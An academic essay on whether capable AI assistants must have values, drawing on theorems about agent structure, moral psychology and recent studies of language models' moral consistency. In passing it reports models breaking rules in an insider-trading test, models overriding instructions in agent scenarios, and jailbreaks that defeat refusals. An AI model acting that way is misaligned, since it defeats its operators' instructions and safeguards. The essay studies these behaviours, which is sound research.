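*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to a result about internal states. Suppose two histories end with the same remark from a resident, but in one her daughter has already heard about the falls. The assistant has to bet on whether the daughter will mention them when she rings. The probability is 75% if she has heard and 25% if she hasn't. An assistant whose memory is the same after both histories must make the same bet in each, or choose at random with the same probabilities. Its chance of winning, averaged over the two histories, is then 50%, when it could have been 75%. So if an assistant does nearly as well as possible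 on bets like this, its memory must differ between the two histories.

This conclusion is about what goes on inside the system, and it requires good performance only on average. But the complete table satisfies it easily. The theorem sets a minimum for the distinctions that a memory must preserve, and the table preserves all of them because its record of past inputs is different after every history.

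Nayebi's informational modularity result applies when the tests come in separate blocks, such as questions about medicines and questions about visitors. To succeed, a system must preserve in memory the distinctions that matter for each block. It doesn't need a separate part for each block, so the result does not guarantee the independently variable parts that Chalmers's account of implementation requires.

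### Why there is no matching theorem for values

A robot with false beliefs about the lift will eventually fail at some task that depends on it, so success can show what an agent knows. But unusual values need not make the robot fail, as long as it has some reason to do what we ask.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues also concerns an agent that is given its goals by someone else. Their ideal agent follows an instruction to bring a nurse and an instruction to lock the residents in their rooms equally well. A robot's competence at these tasks is excellent evidence of what it knows about nurses, doors and locks, but no evidence of whether it would rather help the residents or imprison them, or whether it prefers anything at all.

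Richens and colleagues describe their result as solving one of three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and their own method derives the model from a policy and its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem showed that inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues them. Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they set the goals themselves and can measure how often the agent achieves them, which an inspector trying to discover an assistant's values can't do.

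Another of Nayebi's results comes closest to a theorem about values. It concerns hidden conditions that change which choice is correct. Suppose the sensible answer to "Is anyone coming today?" depends on whether the home is in quarantine, and the latest remark doesn't reveal this. An assistant that answers such questions well must have a memory that registers the quarantine. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to the states that regulate mood and bodily needs in animals, because they can affect behaviour across many tasks at once. The theorem isn't about feelings, and it doesn't show that the assistant cares whether there is a quarantine. A variable that tracks danger would be as useful to an assistant that wanted to hurt people as to one that wanted to protect them.

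Nayebi also points out that the required structure always depends on the tasks. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. If an agent could pass every test either out of concern for the residents or out of concern for the inspector's opinion, success would not require one motive rather than the other.

### The agent structure problem

These theorems partly answer a question Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth later made the question better known and offered a bounty for progress on it. Dovetail, a research group that works on the question, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" in its short account *Agent structure problem*. The conjecture is roughly that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one.

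Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to say what this means. Agent-like behaviour is steering the world towards particular outcomes across a wide range of environments. Agent-like structure has three parts:

- a world model, which starts out ignorant and improves as observations come in;
- a planning module, which picks out possible actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes;
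- a representation of the agent's values, which selects the outcome it prefers.

The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a robot could solve every one by following the left-hand wall, which takes no planning. Altair then imagines running every possible policy in every environment and keeping the ones that do well. Look-up tables would pass this test. To remove them, he suggests limiting the length of the policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, or enlarging the set of environments until a finite table has too few rows. The length bound and the argument about the growing home make these suggestions precise in simple cases.

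Altair hopes that the systems that remain once look-up tables are ruled out will be agents. Ideally, a formula would take a system's length, running time and performance and give the least agent structure it could have. Nobody has found such a formula or defined "amount of agent structure", so Altair says he does not yet have even a conjecture, which would have to be precise enough to be true or false. The limits also need to be chosen carefully, because if the permitted length is too short, no policy performs well and the result would apply to nothing.

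There is some reason to doubt that a program will always contain three separate parts. A program could begin with a rough plan, draw a few guesses about the world that fit its evidence, adjust the plan to work slightly better if those guesses are right, discard the guesses and repeat. In the long run it could reach the same plan as a program that first works out what the world is like, without ever storing an overall picture of the world. Someone reading its code might be unable to tell which lines model the world and which lines plan, and its values might be just as hard to locate. Such a program would generally need more computation than one with separate parts, so a limit on computation as well as length might exclude it, but nobody has proved that it would.

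The giant table may not be a counterexample to the conjecture even if we don't exclude it. One version of the conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in whatever produced the system, just as Yudkowsky placed the consciousness behind his table in the process that computed it. That version might well be true of any table we could come across. If so, an inspector could infer that something with a world model and goals helped produce the table, but not that the table has goals of its own.

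Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is true, we could estimate how much of an agent a system is from its behaviour. If it is false, some systems can perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and these may be safer to build.

The inspector would learn from a proof that something inside the assistant represents values and uses them to choose between outcomes, but not which values they are. Even that is more than any existing theorem establishes. Altair notes that a policy may score well on one measure while actually optimising for another that is sufficiently similar. The carer who fears her dead mother models the world, makes plans and clearly prefers some outcomes to others, so she would meet all three conditions as well as a carer who loves the residents.

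## What the architecture must contain, and whether it must mirror the values

Even without a theorem linking good behaviour to values, we can ask what a system would need inside it to have values. A natural first thought is that its insides must reflect its values, so an assistant that values privacy and safety must have something inside it for each. This could mean at least three things.

- **Separate parts.** The system has one identifiable part for each value, as a mixing desk has one slider for each microphone.
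- **Tracking.** For each value, some state or process inside the system tracks what bears on that value and influences many different decisions. It may be spread out, and it may overlap with others.
- **Generalising.** The mechanism need only carry over properly to new cases, whatever its form.

### Turning up the weight of safety

After a winter of bad accidents, the manager of the care home wants the assistant to give safety twice as much weight. If the assistant uses the rule, an engineer can change one number so that it tells the family when 2 × (*l* + *s*) > *f* + *i*. This changes 3,485 of the 10,000 verdicts, all from "keep private" to "tell", including the verdict on the fraudulent caller but not the one on the romance. If the assistant uses the finished table, the engineer has to rewrite those 3,485 rows one at a time, and she needs the rule or her own judgement to find them because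 nothing in the table marks them.

The versions that calculate part of the answer and look up the rest fall in between. The one that looks up the pair of scores needs 90 new entries. The one that looks up only the difference between the scores cannot be corrected by editing entries, because some cases that now need different answers share an entry. For example, a safety score of 3 and a privacy score of 5 should now give "tell", while scores of 1 and 3 should still give "keep private", but the difference is the same.

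Another assistant might store a thousand cases and answer each new one by copying the answer to the most similar stored case. It generalises, and with a good spread of cases it would usually agree with the rule. But apart from the nurse's scores, no quantity inside it rises as a situation becomes more dangerous. To make it more cautious, the engineer would have to change the answers to about 350 of the thousand cases, if they are a fair sample. Each change would also affect its answers to similar new cases.

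A human carer may have no slider for safety either. Her concern could consist of a memory of someone choking, a habit of looking for trailing wires, and what she learned on a course about hip fractures. If the manager asks her to be more careful, she will probably take more care over wires, medicines and strangers all at once, because she knows they can all be dangerous.

Requiring separate parts therefore seems too strict, since it might imply that people have no values. The copying assistant would qualify if only generalisation were required, so that requirement seems too lax. It also doesn't apply to the complete table, since no case is new to it. Requiring tracking fits best with the idea that a value is a state with a certain functional role, and it leaves open what form that state takes.

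### Phrase books and the same parts in a new order

The best argument that a mind must have structure inside it comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They compare learning a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. You can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest, so you might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the property that phrase books lack *systematicity*, and they argue that thought has it too:

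1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, this is what we would expect.
3. If each thought is a single unit with no parts, it is a mystery why the two abilities always go together.
4. So thoughts have parts, which they share with other thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would bet that most animals are systematic as well. It would be odd if you could teach a creature to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They also discuss an older argument, which assumes that a speaker could in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. That argument rules out "storing all the pairs that define a function", but a critic can reject the assumption because actual people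 understand only finitely many sentences. The argument from systematicity doesn't depend on that assumption.

Weighing values seems systematic in a similar way. Suppose a carer can decide whether a resident's safety outweighs her wish to hide her falls from her daughter. Then the daughter, who drives her mother to hospital every week, admits that she has been having blackouts and begs the carer not to tell her mother. The carer must now weigh the daughter's privacy against the mother's safety. A carer who could handle the falls but had no idea how to think about the blackouts would be as strange as a speaker who understood only one of the sentences about John. The carer can also weigh privacy against safety at home, when deciding whether to read her son's diary.

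The complete table gives sensible answers about both the falls and the blackouts, so an inspector cannot use systematicity to rule it out. Its two rows fit together only because whoever wrote them could weigh privacy against safety.

The argument is also weaker for values than for grammar, because people's values have gaps that their grammar lacks. Someone may be scrupulous about residents' money but careless about the privacy of their love affairs. She could take that privacy into account if asked, but it doesn't occur to her. Systematicity is therefore good evidence that she can weigh both money and privacy, but poor evidence that she cares about both.

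Anyone who agrees with Dancy about reasons faces a further difficulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation requires each part to contribute roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Idioms are exceptions, since knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean does not tell you what it is to kick the bucket. On Dancy's view, moral reasons often behave like idioms. A resident's firmness is normally a reason for silence, but it is a reason for alarm when her nephew told her to insist. Fodor and Pylyshyn suspect that many apparent exceptions in language are not real ones. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves you refreshed, but "good" may mean the same in both phrases, roughly that the thing satisfies our interest in things of that kind. A generalist could similarly say that firmness always matters as a sign of what the resident wants, but that the sign is misleading in the nephew's case.

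### The connectionist reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another through connections of varying strength. They accept that someone could build a symbol-processing machine out of such a network, but they object that a network does not have to be systematic, because it could have a unit for John's loving the girl and nothing for the girl's loving John. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. The connectionists' theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but if they explain it by building a *language of thought*, a system of mental symbols that combine like words, they have offered no alternative to it.

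According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists declined the challenge because they thought the regularities were spurious. Others, such as Paul Smolensky, designed networks that were meant to be systematic without containing a language of thought. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) mentions several such models, including one by Chalmers, but says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. *Systematicity* compares simulations with data from human subjects and reports that two widely used types of network generalised less than people did, while tensor networks, which can process relations, overcame this limitation.

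A simpler reply is that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. Block's machine stores English sentences, which are made of words, but it only matches whole strings. Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that they also require mental processes to be sensitive to the parts. That is fair, but then the explanation is the use of the same parts in many different thoughts, rather than the possession of symbols. A network might reuse parts in this way through patterns of activity spread over thousands of units, even though no single unit stands for John.

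If so, the argument from systematicity supports tracking and gives little support to separate parts. A trained network could have a concern for safety that shapes its answers about falls, fraud and blackouts, without one unit or one number for safety. (Researchers can now look for such patterns inside language models.)

### Which other parts are necessary

A value system needs some way of picking out the features that matter, because a value that nothing could trigger would not affect what the system did. The engineers' rule relies on the nurse for this ability. The ability is harder to supply than it sounds, because dangers can be as different as a loose carpet and a charming new friend who asks about the deeds to the house.

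The case for requiring links to beliefs and planning is nearly as good. If a resident falls and her carer knows that her daughter is on a plane, the carer rings the son instead. A system that had only learned to ring the daughter after a fall would keep ringing her during the flight. It would be responding to danger, but we would hesitate to say that it was trying to keep anyone safe.

Weighing is less clearly necessary. Values conflict, and something has to settle their conflicts, but a system could rank safety strictly above privacy and consult privacy only when nobody was at risk. McDowell's courageous person does not weigh danger against stronger reasons either. It seems enough for each value to affect some decisions. If privacy never affected any, we would have no reason to say the system valued it.

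Learning matters a great deal to people's values. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) describes research on how children revise their beliefs about how far a moral rule extends by watching what other people do and what happens as a result. Adults also go on acquiring moral rules. But someone with amnesia so severe that he can learn nothing new may still be kind to a nurse he doesn't remember from the day before. Learning may be necessary for acquiring good values, and for keeping them good as circumstances change, but not for having them now. If that is right, we should not deny that the complete table has values only because its entries never change.

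### Limits that nothing can outweigh

A carer may often weigh a resident's privacy against their safety, but she does not ask how large a benefit would justify hitting them. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that any system governed by norms must have limits like this, and that language models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* cannot have them. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher scores.

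1. A norm-governed system must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that crossing them is impermissible and not merely costly.
2. It must also have an interrupt that halts whatever it is doing when it threatens to cross a boundary, without first working out whether halting would score higher.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines everything people want from the model into a single score.
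4. A system that maximises a single score will cross any boundary for a large enough gain elsewhere, and it always goes on to the highest-scoring output instead of halting.
5. So language models trained in this way cannot be norm-governed.

To illustrate step 4, Sarma supposes that accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user normally earns 10. The system will give up accuracy as soon as doing so earns 101 points of user satisfaction. Step 2 is meant to prevent a regress. If the alarm worked by reasoning, it would depend on the capacity that might be failing, so checking it would take a second alarm, and so on. Sarma compares the interrupt with the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove.

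Step 1 may be true of some value systems, but it is doubtful as a claim about all of them. Ross held that every prima facie duty can give way to a weightier one, and it would be absurd to conclude that he had no values. A refusal to trade also shows little by itself, since the complete table never trades one thing for another simply because it never weighs anything.

The argument depends most heavily on the move from step 3, which describes how the model was made, to step 4, which describes how it works. Sarma connects them by saying that in these models maximising an objective determines every internal change. But the scoring model is part of the training. When somebody talks to the finished model, it turns the words so far into probabilities for the next word, and a sampling routine picks one. The finished model doesn't need to calculate a reward at any point.

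Suppose the care-home engineers generate a million small programs at random and score each one by adding up its successes on privacy and safety and subtracting a penalty for revealing a diagnosis. They keep the program with the highest score, which might begin with the line "if the message contains a diagnosis, stop". That program does not use the score when it runs, and it would stop at its first line however much safety would improve if it continued. If revealing a diagnosis sometimes added more to the score than the penalty took away in the test cases, a program without that line would probably win. Training on a single score can therefore push a system towards trading everything off, but it does not always produce such a system.

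Sarma accepts the same reasoning about people. Evolution also selected us by a single measure, fitness, but Sarma replies that it produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", whose mechanisms follow their own internal logic. If selection for fitness could produce a brain with real limits, it is hard to see why training for reward could not produce a network with real limits too. Brains and networks may differ in a relevant way, but we would have to examine the networks to find the difference.

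Jailbreaks are better evidence for Sarma's conclusion, since they concern how models behave after training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, and Sarma takes the success of jailbreaks to show that refusals are only heavy weights. However, most of Milgram's participants also gave way under pressure, and Sarma says that people who fail to stop still have the capacity to stop. If giving way does not show that a person lacks this capacity, it does not show that a machine lacks it either, although it is a good reason not to rely on the person or the machine.

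### Acting from ethics

The philosopher James Moor was more relaxed about where a machine's ethics might come from, and thought that training a neural network was one possibility. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, calls a machine an *implicit ethical agent* if its designers have built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. One example is a cash machine that checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. It acts *from* ethics and not merely according to it. (Normal adults are *full* ethical agents, because they also have features such as consciousness and free will.)

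The partial table is an implicit agent, with automatic responses to fixed situations. Moor describes a program with a similar weakness, which records only the last two digits of each year. It compares dates correctly until the end of 1999 and then treats new dates as earlier than old ones, although the program has not changed.

The complete table is harder to classify. Moor writes that an explicit agent "will have, or at least act as if it had", general principles that it adjusts to fit the situation. The complete table acts exactly as if it had such principles, so by this wording it is an explicit agent, even though it does not process ethical information in any ordinary sense. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor's later version of the article, omits the "as if" clause, so an explicit agent must actually have the principles. This seems the better definition, because otherwise acting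 from ethics could be the same as acting according to it. But both versions recommend judging a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions, and the complete table would pass that test.

Moor says the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Humans seem to be a mixture of the two.

### Stored values in human moral judgement

A good carer knocks before entering a resident's room, without thinking about privacy each time. If much of human morality works like this, we can't rule out that a value system could include something like a table.

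The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) argues that moral judgement draws on two ways of learning and choosing that computer scientists first distinguished. A *model-based* system learns what leads to what, and chooses actions by their expected results. A *model-free* system stores a value for each action in each kind of situation, and chooses the available action with the highest value. If an action with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, the system might raise the stored value to 1.5. It keeps no record of what made the action good. Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) makes a similar proposal and adds a third system that responds reflexively to rewards and punishments.

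Experimenters can tell the two systems apart by a procedure called *devaluation*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then feed it until it loses interest in food and put it back beside the lever. Under some conditions the rat carries on pressing, as if pressing were good in itself, but under others it does not, which suggests that it knows the lever only brings food. Cushman concludes that rats have both systems.

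A model-free system would cope badly with the manager's request to give safety more weight. As Cushman explains, it cannot use a change in one stored value to adjust its behaviour everywhere, because it has no record of how one value depends on another. It has to learn the new values by trial and error.

There is some evidence that people store moral values in this way. Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend acts of violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than those of people who only watched or who made similar harmless movements. Since nobody expected any harm, the aversion seems to attach to the action itself. Cushman uses the same idea to explain why most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but few would push a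 man in front of it to save five. On this account, people are averse to pushing someone because, unlike flipping a switch, it has usually turned out badly in their experience.

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong. A new carer, for example, may dread changing a dressing but not disapprove of it. Ayars also finds little evidence for one of the theory's main predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements. These objections suggest that moral judgement depends on more than stored values, but Cushman never claimed that it depends on them alone.

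A system with stored values is also less like a look-up table than it first appears, because it compares the values of several actions before choosing one. Some theories of habit describe something closer to a look-up table. According to *The Law of Recency*, a person stores each situation together with her response to it, and when the situation recurs she retrieves the most recent pair, so the table is continually updated. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes a tendency to repeat past actions that does not depend directly on whether they brought any reward. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* warns against equating habit with model-free learning, because reward drives model-free learning while habits persist whatever the outcome. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free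 Control*, suspect that habits involve several kinds of stored link. The carer may therefore knock because of a stored entry that links the door to knocking and contains no value.

### What has to surround a habit

Even if it does, her knock seems to express respect for privacy, and we should be able to explain why the table's "keep private" expresses no such respect. One difference is how each came about. Cushman cites evidence that people can acquire stored values by watching others, by being instructed, and by working out what would have happened if they had acted differently. The carer may have started knocking because a colleague explained why it mattered, or because she once walked in on someone undressing and was sorry. The table never had the nurses' reasons for its entries.

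The architecture must also contain something that determines when the entry applies. On Cushman's account, some human entries concern very abstract actions, such as choosing to harm someone as a step in a plan. Someone who pushes a man in front of the trolley is using him to stop it, so harming him is part of the plan, whereas someone who diverts the trolley does not need anyone to be on the other track. A stored aversion to harming people can distinguish these cases only if another part of the mind represents the plan and what each step is for.

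It must also be possible to override a habit. The people with the fake gun felt an aversion to pulling the trigger but did it anyway, because they knew nobody would get hurt. A carer who normally knocks goes straight in on hearing a resident choking.

Something also has to determine how far to trust stored rules in general. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, studied this in four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a simple comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, they read about the outcome. For one group, chosen at random, following the rule always turned out well and breaking it badly, while for the other group the reverse was true.

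In the first experiment, the proportion of participants who broke the rule rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last when breaking rules led to good outcomes. It fell from 56% to 44% when following them did. The dilemmas involved different actions, and judging by computer models of the choices, many participants had learned which way of deciding to rely on rather than which actions to perform. Their learning also carried over to decisions about real donations. These results partly answer Ayars's complaint about missing evidence, since the two groups differed only in how their choices had turned out. But they are better evidence for a control system above the stored rules than for stored values attached to particular actions.

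Habit shows, then, that tables can belong to a value system. An entry belongs to one if the system's concerns helped to put it there and can still overrule or replace it. Engineers could build an assistant this way, with stored answers for everyday requests and a slower process that handles unusual ones and corrects the stored answers. To tell whether the table belonged to a value system, an inspector would have to find out what writes its rows and what can stop the assistant from acting on them.

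A case on the home's dementia ward would be harder to judge. Suppose a retired nurse goes round every evening pulling blankets up over the other residents, and can no longer say why. The staff could run a kind of devaluation test by watching her on a hot night. If she leaves the blanket off a man who is sweating, she probably still cares about his comfort. If she covers him anyway, perhaps only the habit is left, though she would not have it if she had never cared about her patients.

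## Do language models choose as if they had a value system?

Recent studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that such findings have led many researchers to credit language models with moral expertise. He thinks plausible advice isn't enough to show that they have it.

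May and his co-authors distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A popular advice column is evidence of performance. To look for competence, some researchers now test whether a model's answers are coherent with one another rather than whether they are acceptable.

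### Good answers and good imitations

Haas, May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities set out the distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). One of their worries is the *facsimile problem*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) explains this as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

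The complete table would be a perfect facsimile, and language models could become imperfect facsimiles because their training data includes most of the moral dilemmas that experts have published, along with what people wrote about them. A model that does well on a famous dilemma may be like the care-home assistant that did well on its thousand stored cases.

Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to write questions that no model has seen and for which the obvious guess is wrong. Testers should also run each question in many versions, changing some details that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is mentioned, but not when only the day is different.

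The format of a question also affects models' answers, though it should not. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or pick from a list. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers.

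### The same dilemma in other words

Libert and colleagues turned this idea into four measurements of whether a model has a *coherent* policy, which stays the same when nothing morally relevant changes and responds when something does. They do not say which policy the model should have.

- **Stability.** Rewording a case should not change how often the model chooses each option.
- **Monotonicity.** If one factor, such as the size of the harm, keeps growing and everything else stays the same, the model may change its verdict, but it should not go back and forth. The score divides the net change by the total movement. A model that acts in 10%, 50%, 30%, 70% and 90% of runs as the harm grows has moved 120 points to travel 80, so it scores 0.67, before a correction for chance.
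- **Decisiveness.** The model should usually give the same verdict when it meets the same kind of case again. If it takes an action in a proportion *p* of runs, the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a coin flip, 0.64 when *p* is 90% and 1 when the model never varies.
- **Pareto viability.** When everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the model should choose it. If it does so in a proportion *c* of runs, the score is 2*c* − 1, so guessing scores 0.

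The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a model that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

The nine models in the study each played an agent in three scenarios. In the first, the agent detects a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to intervene although its instructions say to wait for approval. In the second, the agent works in technical support and has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial firm wants a direct answer about how the firm uses personal data, but the agent is instructed to link to the privacy policy instead.

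Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity. The leak, for instance, ranges from a contained breach to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. They also wrote 50 versions in which an extra fact, such as a manager's permission to intervene, settles the choice one way or the other, and ran each 20 times. That makes 3,500 trials per scenario and 10,500 per model.

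| Model | Leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest shift from rewording (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
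| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

The most striking results are in the last column. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took an action under one wording of a scenario and almost never took it under another. A good score in one scenario also didn't predict a good score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak scenario and 0.21 on the data policy scenario.

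Still, the choices were mostly orderly. Monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension, which is roughly what one would hope for. This also suggests a milder reading of the 99 points, which come from the level of severity at which wording mattered most. The model may have been close to changing its recommendation at that level anyway. The wording of a question can also sway a person who finds two options almost equally good. But equivalent wordings should not make a carer confident of opposite answers.

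High scores need interpretation too. Several models did well on the leak by going along with the engineer whatever the stakes, unless an extra fact settled the matter. A default with a couple of exceptions could produce the same choices. A default with no exceptions would score 1 for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, but it would get half of the settled cases wrong, so its Pareto viability and overall score would be 0. Libert and colleagues accept that a firm preference may be the easiest way to score well on the first three conditions. They advise against rewarding models for high scores in training, since this might produce rigid rule-followers.

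A model can also lose points for being firm. Claude Sonnet answered the customer's question about data at every level of sensitivity, which made it very decisive. It still insisted on a direct answer after the legal team reported errors in the firm's internal documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. Kimi usually followed the instruction to hold back, and it scored about as well.

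Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be something we can meaningfully align with anyone's values. That conclusion seems too strong for three scenarios, all chosen because reasonable people could go either way. In an appendix, they report results on an older test in which a model playing a stock trader can use inside information. They varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53% at a higher one, but Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. So some models can consistently refuse to do something clearly wrong, at least when only the randomness changes.

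The results fit two very different explanations, a view Libert and colleagues share. A model might have a settled policy that the wording of the question partly obscures. Or it might have no settled policy, only a tendency to continue each text in a likely way, in which case the variation in its choices is not a deviation from an underlying policy.

### Can the choices form a ranking?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a more basic kind of order, transitivity. If a system always picks the worse of two wrongs according to some scale of wrongness, and it picks A over B and B over C, it must also pick A over C.

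The researchers used seven kinds of wrong from a psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and violations of liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each kind, they had a one-sentence situation in each of six bands of severity. They paired the seven situations in each band in all 21 possible ways and asked five language models which situation in each pair was morally worse, then asked again with the order reversed. The six bands in two orders gave 12 choice sets for each model and 60 altogether.

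The models had to answer "1" or "2", and Wasson and colleagues read off the probability of each answer before the model produced any text. With people, researchers can only estimate such probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. It isn't obvious what counts as transitive when answers are probabilities instead of single choices, so Wasson and colleagues tried three standards.

- **The weak utility model.** There is a single ranking, and in every pair the situation that it ranks as worse has at least a 50% chance of being the answer.
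- **The high certainty model.** The same, but the chance must be at least 90%.
- **The general random utility model.** There may be several rankings, and the system draws one of them at random each time it chooses.

The third standard is neither stricter nor looser than the first. Suppose a carer's ranking of three wrongs depends on her mood. On a third of days she ranks them, from worst to least bad, as cruelty, dishonesty, disloyalty. On another third she ranks them dishonesty, disloyalty, cruelty, and on the rest disloyalty, cruelty, dishonesty. She therefore judges cruelty worse than dishonesty two-thirds of the time, and likewise dishonesty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty. Her choices form a cycle, so they fail the weak utility model, but they satisfy the random utility model because she has a consistent ranking on any given day.

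Her colleague always judges cruelty worse than dishonesty and dishonesty worse than disloyalty, but when he compares cruelty with disloyalty, he judges each worse half the time. He satisfies the weak utility model but not the random utility model, because any ranking that agrees with his first two judgements also puts cruelty above disloyalty, so he would have to judge cruelty worse every time.

Of the 60 choice sets, 36 satisfied the weak utility model, 8 the high certainty model and 13 the random utility model. GPT-5.2 did best, satisfying them in 10, 6 and 5 of its 12 sets respectively. No language model met any of these standards in all 12 of its sets.

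Thirty-six transitive sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce, so something was giving the models' choices an order. There are 2<sup>21</sup>, or about two million, ways to answer 21 questions, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking of the seven situations. If a system answered by tossing coins, only about one set in 416 would be transitive.

The rankings may not reflect anything moral. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two situations in each pair, the ranking changed in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity band. Even two neighbours trading places counted as a change, but some changes were drastic. In one band, Grok ranked physical harm first under one order of presentation and sixth out of seven under the other, and most of the other wrongs also switched ends of the ranking. A simple habit of choosing by position could have that effect. If a tester always lists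 the wrongs in the same sequence, a system that always answers "1" will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and the exact reverse of it when the tester swaps the pairs.

### What averaging can create

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before they look for a pattern. When Wasson and colleagues did this, four of the five language models satisfied both the weak and the random utility models. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. But the averaged rankings matched none of those from the individual sets.

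An invented example shows how this can happen. Each row gives the probability that a system judges the first wrong worse than the second.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruelty worse than dishonesty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Dishonesty worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty worse than disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Both sets are cyclic, in opposite directions, and fail all three standards. Their average ranks cruelty first, dishonesty second and disloyalty third, and satisfies the weak and random utility models.

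Wasson and colleagues call such rankings illusory. They are right that the rankings don't show what decides any particular answer, but an average can also reveal a real leaning. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that had a ranking. However, human raters had judged the physical harms to be more severe than the acts of disloyalty in every band. The models might therefore have been responding to how bad each situation was rather than to the kind of wrong it involved, which would be no bad thing in a system that is supposed to care about people.

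### Would people do better?

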